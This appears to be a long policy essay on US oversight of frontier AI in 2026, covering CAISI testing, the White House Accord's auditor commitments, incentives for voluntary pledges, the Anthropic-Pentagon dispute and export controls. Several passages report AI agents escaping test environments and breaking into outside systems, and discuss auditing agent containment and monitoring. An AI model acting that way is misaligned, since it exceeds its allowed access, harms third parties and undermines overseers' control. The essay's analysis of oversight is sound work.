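In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication resume. In a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

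The pause was either short or incomplete. Eight days after Budd's office published the letter, CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model. It rated the model's general abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The Kimi K3 results followed two weeks later. By November, however, the Associated Press was again reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Later that month CAISI released draft guidance on measuring uplift, but this covers how to test models and does not replace published results.

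Both July reports were about Chinese models, which is politically convenient but also has a practical reason. CAISI uses confidential information from American developers to test their models before release, and a developer that feared an embarrassing report might stop supplying that information. The public therefore has to rely largely on what American companies choose to disclose about their models.

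For each company, CAISI could publish how many serious flaws it had found, how many the company had fixed and how long the repairs took. It could do this without revealing how any flaw worked, and the figures would show whether OpenAI's one-day repair was typical.

### Legal protection for shared information

A company that tells the government about a security flaw takes a legal risk. A journalist could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, a customer could sue, or a regulator could use the report against the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks for some information.

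The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", roughly information about attacks and weaknesses, and "defensive measures", roughly ways of countering them. It exempts what companies share from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, limits their liability for sharing and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) also lists antitrust protection and limits on how regulators may use the information.

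Congress has been extending the Act for short periods. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it, most recently until 30 September 2026. In August 2026 the Senate voted 90 to 6 to extend it to 11 December, according to Bright Defense's *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration* (2026). The House approved an extension to the same date, according to Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026). If Trump signed it, the Act's protections will end on 11 December unless Congress extends them again. The House has also backed a much longer renewal in its annual defence bill.

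The Act would probably cover a report on the ChatGPT Agent flaws, but probably not a model's weights or its score on a biology test. For these, a company has to rely on any confidentiality terms it has agreed to and on more general laws. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authority. Neither expires in December, but they restrict disclosure and do not generally stop an agency from using a company's test results against it.

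A lapse would therefore probably do more damage to GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, than to CAISI's tests. Anthropic promised in June to take part in the clearinghouse, where companies would share the kind of information that the Act covers.

### Specific repairs or wider change

There is good evidence that government testing led to specific repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic both described flaws that government testers had found and changes they had made in response, and NIST endorsed the general account. Both companies also use other outside testers, who might have found some of these flaws anyway. But the ChatGPT Agent attack required an unusual mix of skills, and OpenAI's own security testing had not found it.

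There is less evidence of wider change. The clearest example within one company is Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards. A second example involves another agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. It worked with Anthropic on a classifier that detects nuclear misuse, which Anthropic deployed on real Claude conversations. Anthropic promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar. If they did, Anthropic's cooperation would have improved safety across the industry.

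Anthropic made broader promises when it announced the return of Fable 5. It said it would quickly report serious jailbreaks and give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft the kind of common jailbreak scale it had discussed with the White House. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

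CAISI's testing does little to explain these promises. The export controls are a more likely explanation, and they followed a finding by Amazon, not CAISI. In their accounts of working with CAISI, the companies do not mention postponing a launch because of its findings. The agreements have made some products safer, but there is little sign that they have changed how companies decide when a model is ready.

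## The September 2026 accord and its outside auditors

CAISI's agreements let a government agency look for flaws in a model. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each developer would hire private auditors to examine how well it controls its models. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. The first deadlines fall on 31 December, so in early December outsiders could judge the Accord only by its terms.

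### The four commitments

The text takes up one page, with a second for the signatures, and Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
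2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

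Large companies already manage their finances in a similar way. Staff follow controls on spending, an internal audit department checks the controls, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. The design depends on keeping these jobs separate, because people who run a control have a reason to report that it works.

As written, the Accord covers more risks than Trump's pre-release review and covers them earlier. Its controls apply from training onwards, so they would have applied to the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July.

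Mascellino connects the wording about hacking to that incident and similar ones. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. All three companies presumably had some internal controls at the time, so the promise to let outsiders check those controls adds more than the promise to have them.

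The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless.

### Who signed and who did not

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a keynote at a company event that day. In December, the White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

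Microsoft and Amazon are the most conspicuous absentees, since both had joined the 2023 commitments. Mascellino doesn't explain their absence, and neither does Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Microsoft, at least, does not seem to object to outside scrutiny. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release. It also calls for qualified third parties to assess models, with more scrutiny as the risk grows. These proposals go well beyond the Accord, but they do not explain why Microsoft stayed out, since OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked for binding federal laws and both signed.

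No Chinese developer signed either, so the Accord does nothing about models such as Kimi K3.

### The task force

On the day of the signing, Trump planned to create a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times. Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which may be the same body.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It has three vice chairs:

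- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law;
- Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering in 2025;
- Scott Kupor, who became head of the government's personnel office the same year.

The vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Sacks had urged Trump not to sign Executive Order 14409. None of these eight people is an AI safety researcher or works at CAISI, although the task force could call on CAISI's staff.

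Clayton's background may be useful because he knows how the law makes companies submit to outside auditors. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, from 2017 to 2020.

The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the last of the companies' current deadlines. The task force could say whether the companies had met their deadlines, but it would probably have few or no audit results to draw on.

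The task force cannot fine a company for breaking the Accord, because no statute gives it that power. But several of its members run agencies that have legal powers over companies, so signatories still have reason to take its requests seriously.

The task force also speaks publicly alongside the companies whose promises it follows up on. At the 3 December meeting that set the deadlines, officials and companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The assessment may well be right, but after reassuring the public together with the companies, the task force will find it awkward to announce that one of them has fallen short.

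### The dates agreed in December

The Accord had no dates until that meeting. The White House published them on X the same evening, and Stan (2026) reported them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
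| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict they must be, and whether they will match other companies' |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the Accord | What happens if the committee finds a breach |

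Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could spend January commenting on a company's draft standards, which might improve them, but it would then be judging the company against rules it had helped to write. The board committee may also have little to review except plans if it meets on or before 31 January.

The December statement also makes the division of work in the Accord less clear. In September, the internal team was to check the company's monitoring and the external auditor was to assess the controls. In December, the companies promised an internal team and an external auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor that monitors models day to day is one of the controls, so someone else would have to audit its work. The White House probably worded the statement loosely, and each company could define the auditor's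 role in their contract.

The companies have no known date for completing a first audit, fixing what it finds or publishing the result. They have no common standard yet, although their regular meetings could produce one. The Accord contains no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding".

### How an audit could run

Suppose that a signatory hires an auditor to examine one control, the system that keeps AI agents contained while the company tests them.

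They would first settle the scope, which should include unreleased models and the company's internal use of them. An audit of only released products would miss the type of model that broke into Hugging Face. They would also have to decide what the auditor will do, because the Accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" and the two jobs differ. An evaluator measures what a model can do or tends to do, while an auditor checks whether the company's controls worked over a given period. A company could perhaps satisfy the Accord by paying for a set of model tests, which would provide little evidence of whether staff responded to alarms.

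Under the Accord, each company writes its own minimum standards, which can be vague or specific. A standard such as "We monitor our agents appropriately" is useless to an auditor, because nearly any practice would pass. A better one would require the company to record every action of every agent that could reach the internet, and to have a person review each serious alert within an hour. The incident practices that NIST, CISA and the NSA issued in October would be a reasonable starting point for a common set of standards.

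The auditor then needs access to records that show whether the system worked as intended, because policies and interviews show only how it is supposed to work. Accountants usually examine a sample of records, but this works badly for rare failures. If the company ran 5,000 agent tests in three months and 50 (1%) were unmonitored, an auditor who picked 60 tests at random would have only about a 45% chance of finding any of the unmonitored ones. With 300 tests, the chance would be about 95%.

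Small error rates also matter more here than in accounting. Mistakes in 1% of a company's invoices will rarely change its accounts much, but a single unmonitored agent could break into someone else's servers. The auditor should therefore use software to check all 5,000 tests. It should take the list of tests from the computing cluster's records, because an unmonitored test may be missing from the monitoring log. Then it should try to defeat the control, for example by having an agent attempt a forbidden action in a safe copy of the system.

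Outside groups can do useful work of this kind. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened the monitoring.

Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection on the day he signed the Accord. Duball quotes him saying it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because the models are so complex. That is a fair point about predicting what a model will do, but checking whether the company monitored all 5,000 tests is much easier.

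### Independence and payment

Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that the Accord names no auditors. The companies therefore have to decide who is competent and independent enough. Few organisations have all the necessary skills. Accounting firms know how to test controls and document evidence, but most of their staff have never tried to get an AI agent past a monitor. Specialist evaluators have that experience but are less practised at testing controls and documenting evidence. A joint team would be the obvious solution, at least for the first audits.

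Auditor independence is harder to arrange in a small field where people often change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, discloses that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. This does not mean they slanted the work. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it, so an audit contract should include a waiting period before the auditor can take a job there.

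The company will presumably pay the auditor. Anthropic's draft bill would have allowed this as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again. A multi-year contract that the company could not end because of a bad report would reduce the pressure to please the company. The six companies could also pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, but that would be a larger step and would need an administrator whom all six trusted.

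### Findings and publication

At the end of the example audit, the auditor might report that the company monitored 4,950 of its 5,000 tests, and that its staff reviewed most alerts on time but took two days to review one. The company would need to know which of these failures is serious and how quickly to fix it. The Accord provides for the company to fix problems, but it has no known deadline for fixes and no known rule that a company must hold back a model while a serious problem remains.

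The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and there is no known promise to share them with the public or the task force. The December statement requires the companies to announce only their plans for controls, so a company could meet every deadline without naming its auditor.

Lawsuits give companies a reason to keep findings private. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. A written finding that a company knew about a weak control could help the people suing it. To avoid creating such evidence, a company might ask for a narrower audit or ask to hear the findings by telephone.

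A short public statement would avoid most of this trouble. It could list the auditor, the systems and period covered, the standard used and the overall conclusion, and leave out anything that would help an attacker. Customers and officials could then at least tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

### What the law adds to a financial audit

Financial auditors face many of the same problems, which Congress addressed in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so Andersen had a lot to lose from criticising its client.

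| Question | Financial audit of a listed company | Safety audit under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the company have one? | Federal securities law requires it | The company promised to |
| What standard does the auditor apply? | Accounting rules common to all companies | The company's own minimum standards, unless the signatories agree on common ones |
| Who hires the auditor? | A board committee of independent directors | The company; which part of it is not specified |
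| Who checks the auditor? | A national board that inspects audit firms | No one has that job |
| Who sees the conclusion? | The public | The board committee; no promise to publish is known |
| What can happen to a careless auditor? | Fines, a ban on auditing, or lawsuits by investors | Whatever its contract and general law provide |

Under the 2002 Act, auditors may not keep a client's books or provide it with certain other services, and the partner in charge of the audit must change every five years. At larger companies, auditors must also give an opinion on the internal controls behind the accounts. This requirement is the closest parallel to the Accord, because the auditor judges whether a system of checks works as well as whether the final numbers are right. If an auditor discovers serious lawbreaking and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor may have to inform the SEC.

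The signatories could copy some of these rules immediately. Their board committees could hire the auditors, refuse to buy consulting from them and replace the lead auditor every few years. But the signatories cannot give the public a right to sue a careless auditor or create an inspector that audit firms must obey. Those protections require a statute, or at least a regulator with existing authority.

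The comparison has limits because accountants have had generations to learn what misleading accounts look like, and still miss frauds, while nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. A law that fixed detailed safety criteria in 2026 might therefore have required the wrong tests by 2027. Congress could instead require the audit and let an agency update the criteria, much as it requires companies to publish accounts but doesn't write the accounting rules.

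### What a board committee can do

The strongest reason to involve the board is that executives can ignore their own staff. As Basu noted, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Under the Accord, the staff who run the controls and the internal team that checks them both report to directors, so a warning could reach people who are not responsible for releasing the product on time.

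But in 2024, well before these events, OpenAI had given a committee of its board the power to delay releases. The public does not know whether the warnings reached that committee. If they did not, the company needs better reporting. If they did, the committee did not prevent the harm, and the company needs one with more expertise or more willingness to use its power.

Independence is a problem here too, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can decide who sits on its board. Directors who neither work for the company nor do business with it may pass the usual tests of independence, but they still know he can remove them. For a founder-controlled company, a published outside audit would be a better safeguard than the committee alone.

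The committee would also need the power to block a model's release. Under the Accord, it should ensure that the company fixes the problems reported to the committee, but directors who meet every few months cannot do that if the company can release a model between meetings. A simple rule would solve this by barring the company from releasing a model with an unresolved serious finding unless the committee votes to allow it.

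### The arguments over self-policing

At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The best argument for this approach is speed. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus in Congress was "elusive". The six companies agreed to outside audits without waiting for Congress, and they could revise the terms at their next meeting. However, those revisions could also weaken the terms, and no one outside the meeting would have a vote.

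Sacks went further than most of the signatories, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the Accord as a start, which is closer to the truth, because a company has not accepted much responsibility if it faces no consequences for breaking its promise. Zuckerberg also spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine. Confidential audits would do little to build that confidence, since people would have to take the companies' word about the auditors as well as the models.

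Critics want the government to set the standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would be modeled on how the government already classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. A federal standard would fill the largest gap in the Accord by giving auditors at all six companies the same criteria.

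The proposal describes outside review of AI as coming only after the fact, but CAISI has tested unreleased models for years. The proposal also gives agencies six months to publish the hazard levels, which is probably too short. NIST took 18 months to produce an AI framework without any such levels, and agreeing on them would be harder.

California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Ziosi calls this "trust but verify" and argues that the state still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. Under the Accord, companies also design their own practices, but they choose who verifies the results.

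Voluntary testing has already led OpenAI and Anthropic to repair real flaws. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center therefore went too far when he told NPR that legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers were the "only way" to reduce the risks of AI. But he is right that the race makes audits harder to act on. If an auditor finds a serious weakness a week before launch, the company has to choose between fixing it and keeping its place in the market, because the five other signatories have not promised to wait.

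## Threatened laws, contracts and export controls as reasons to comply

A developer that delays a launch to fix a weakness loses money, and the Accord imposes no penalty if it launches anyway. It may still keep its promise because its staff care about safety, because customers ask about it or because an accident would be expensive. It may also comply because Congress might pass a strict law if companies break their promises, or because officials might use contracts or export controls against a company that displeases them.

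### The economics of a threatened law

Economists first worked out the effect of a threatened law in studies of pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997; journal version 1998) models a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while a legislature might legislate.

The regulator asks the company to cut its pollution by some amount. If the company agrees, it pays for the cuts and no law follows. If it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p, and complying with that law costs the company L. A company that cares only about profit will accept any agreement that costs less than p × L, its expected loss from refusing.

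A company facing a weak threat therefore needs to promise only a little, and the public may get less protection than the law would have given it. The outcome also depends on bargaining power. A strong regulator can push the company close to the most it would accept, while a strong company can offer little more than the regulator would expect to get by waiting for the legislature. Thomas Lyon, John Maxwell and Steven Hackett studied a related case, in which companies try to prevent or weaken a law by acting before anyone negotiates with them.

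Suppose a law would cost each AI developer $100 million, and each thinks it has a 20% chance of passing. A joint pledge that prevents the law is worth up to $20 million to each company (0.20 × $100 million). If the pledge requires a safeguard that costs each company $12 million, the group still benefits, because each company expects to be $8 million better off than without the pledge.

A company deciding alone reaches a different conclusion, because Congress may hardly notice if it breaks the pledge while the others keep it. If one defection raises the probability of a law by only 5 percentage points (d = 0.05), the company saves $12 million by breaking the pledge and adds only $5 million (d × L) to its expected losses. It would not pay for any safeguard that cost more than $5 million.

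The table extends the example to four developers whose defections each add the same 5 points.

| Companies that break the pledge | Probability of a law | Expected cost to a company that keeps it | Expected cost to a company that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $12 million | – |
| One | 5% | $17 million | $5 million |
| Two | 10% | $22 million | $10 million |
| Three | 15% | $27 million | $15 million |
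| All four | 20% | – | $20 million |

Whatever the others do, each company is $7 million better off breaking the pledge. If one other company has already broken it, keeping it costs $17 million and breaking it costs $10 million. If all four break it, each expects to lose $20 million, compared with $12 million if all four keep it. Each of the Accord's six signatories would have even less influence. If their defections counted equally, each would add about 3.3 points, so a company acting alone would spend at most $3.3 million to keep the pledge.

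The original model does not have this problem because its regulator negotiates with a single firm or with a representative of the whole industry (Segerson and Wu, 2006). Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied many firms that together had to meet a pollution target or face a tax. They found that some firms would join even though others contributed nothing.

Suppose, in the example, that Congress would drop the bill if at least three of the four developers had the safeguard, but would otherwise pass it with a probability of 20%. If only three have it, each stays because leaving would save $12 million but add $20 million to its expected losses. The fourth also avoids the law, without paying for the safeguard. A clear threshold can therefore keep companies complying, whereas a vague promise to "do better" leaves each one hoping that its own breach won't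 matter.

### What would change the calculation

The example assumes that the pledge removes the threat completely. If the pledge only cut the probability from 20% to 10%, it would be worth $10 million to each company, and even a united industry would not pay for the safeguard. The example also leaves out the safeguard's other benefits. If the safeguard saved a company $8 million in lawsuits and lost customers, its net cost would be $4 million, and the company would buy it without any pledge.

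Keeping a promise could make a law more likely by showing legislators that the safeguard is affordable, which would weaken the threat of a law as a reason to comply. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A company that fears this has a reason to stay out of a program even if it could easily afford it.

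Monitoring matters because Congress cannot react to a breach that nobody discovers. If outsiders discover only half of all breaches, the most a company would spend to comply on its own falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. This is a good reason to publish at least the conclusions of the Accord's audits.

Expulsion would add a loss that falls only on the company that breaks the promise. In the example, this loss would have to be at least $7 million to make compliance worthwhile, or $19 million if half of all breaches went undiscovered. Congress could create a similar loss by exempting members in good standing from a law, because an expelled company would then face the full 20% risk alone. The Accord has no known procedure for expelling a member.

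Companies can also lobby to make the threatened law less likely. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, modeled both the strictness of the law and its probability, which depends on lobbying. In the example, if four companies could halve the probability by spending $1 million each on lobbying, each would gain $9 million, compared with $8 million from the safeguard, and the public would get no safeguard. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, cautioned that a voluntary agreement can even raise companies' costs and leave society worse off.

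### How credible is a federal law?

By early December 2026, Congress had several proposals for frontier models but had enacted none of them. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bipartisan Senate bill from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar was reportedly on hold before its introduction. Anthropic was revising its own draft, and OpenAI's blueprint was a proposal to Congress, not a bill.

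Trump's statements and actions don't make clear whether companies should expect binding federal rules. In December 2025 he called for a federal law to override state law, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard to Congress, according to Ropes & Gray. In May he postponed the order on frontier models over worries about American competitiveness, then signed a similar one 12 days later, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Accord also allows for its measures to become law.

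Many developers would therefore welcome the federal law Trump has asked for. If it cost a company $100 million but freed it from state rules that would have cost $120 million, the company would want the law passed, and the threat of it would give the company no reason to comply with a voluntary framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for binding federal rules. They have more reason to fear a badly designed law, or a strict one that leaves state rules in place, than federal legislation as such.

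In the example, a $12 million safeguard pays for itself only if the industry thinks a costly law is at least 12% likely. Outsiders can only guess whether the real probability is that high. The House speaker called consensus "elusive" in September, and the strictest state bills have failed, which suggests that a strict federal law is unlikely. But senators of both parties were close to proposing a bill in 2026, and a serious accident could make one popular within days.

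The possibility of an accident also changes the estimate of d. Quietly skipping a test may barely affect Congress, but a disaster caused by one company's model could lead Congress to pass a law covering the whole industry. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and by the end of September six companies had signed the Accord. A developer should therefore judge a broken commitment by the harm it could lead to, and competitors have a selfish reason to care about each other's safeguards.

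### Contracts and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government is also a customer, and it can be selective about what it buys without a new law. Before signing a contract, an agency could require a developer to show test results or an outside audit, and a developer that refused would lose the sale.

The threat of losing a government contract could be a stronger incentive than a law that may never pass. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A company that expected a 10% profit on the full $200 million would lose $20 million if it lost such an agreement, more than the $7 million that made compliance worthwhile in the example. But in 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to make a company drop safeguards.

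The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides did not dispute most of them. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated surveillance with AI.

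On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive government systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the first threat would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second would have treated it as essential to national security.

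Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

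Agencies outside the military also cut off Claude within days, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic on the company's classifier for nuclear misuse, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. It is unclear from the judge's account whether the orders covered the classifier.

### Two courts, two answers

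The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. A federal district judge in California ruled for the company in August. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the company by two votes to one.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 defence procurement provision, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
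| Must the supplier be hostile? | The statute refers to an "adversary", and Anthropic did not fit the definition | No; the supplier's conduct matters, not its motive |
| Deference on national security | Some, but an "empty invocation" of it is not enough | "More deference" to the Pentagon |
| Result | Illegal retaliation for speech, no fair process and no authority under the statute | The designation stands |

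The government's main factual argument in California was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It had largely dropped this argument by the time of the ruling, after Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust the company, partly because of how Anthropic had criticised it in the press. The judge, Rita Lin, accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers but found that it had punished Anthropic for that criticism.

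The Pentagon's own conduct also undermined its case. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". By April the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use the company's Mythos model.

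The D.C. Circuit took a different view, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war. At a May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

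Their September ruling depended on the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 act, which covers people who "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant foreign spies and saboteurs. The majority replied that "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully and "deny" can mean to refuse permission, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in a narrow reading, but its summary of the dissent identifies the main problem with the ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable would now count as a risk.

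This matters for voluntary frameworks because many safety promises limit how a model can be used. A developer that promises not to let its model help design a pathogen must be willing to refuse a customer. Under the majority's reading, a federal agency could exclude the developer for that willingness. An agency probably would not do so over a pathogen, but companies have to judge in advance which refusals will anger officials.

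On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

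Hegseth's threats put much more at stake than the $20 million in the contract example, but Anthropic still refused. A model in which companies care only about profit does not explain this well. Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" agree, though Anthropic may also have thought it would lose staff and customers by giving in. Its refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon. Hegseth had told the company that other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to a news article in the court record.

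### The export controls of June 2026

In June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June and describes the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Bloomberg published the department's letter four days later.

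The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce did not have to publish a rule or hold a hearing first. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the security concern. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), officials had found ways round the safeguards. Two days after the shutdown, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling weaknesses in Fable, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

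Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented". The most detailed analysis of their legality is an essay on a blog of the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which sets out several objections:

- **The regulation did not match the order.** Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals everywhere. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
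- **Using a model may not be an export.** Under the rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code.
- **The model may have been too public to control.** The export regulations have an exception for software that its owner has already distributed widely.

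Commerce's best reply to the second objection is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. If a model's answers can be used to copy its abilities, selling access could amount to releasing the technology. The essay responds that the rules already deal with a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but sharing that version with a foreigner inside the country does not count as an export.

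Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision fits the government's concern better than the rule on military intelligence does, but it does not settle whether remote access is an export. The essay calls the directive's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

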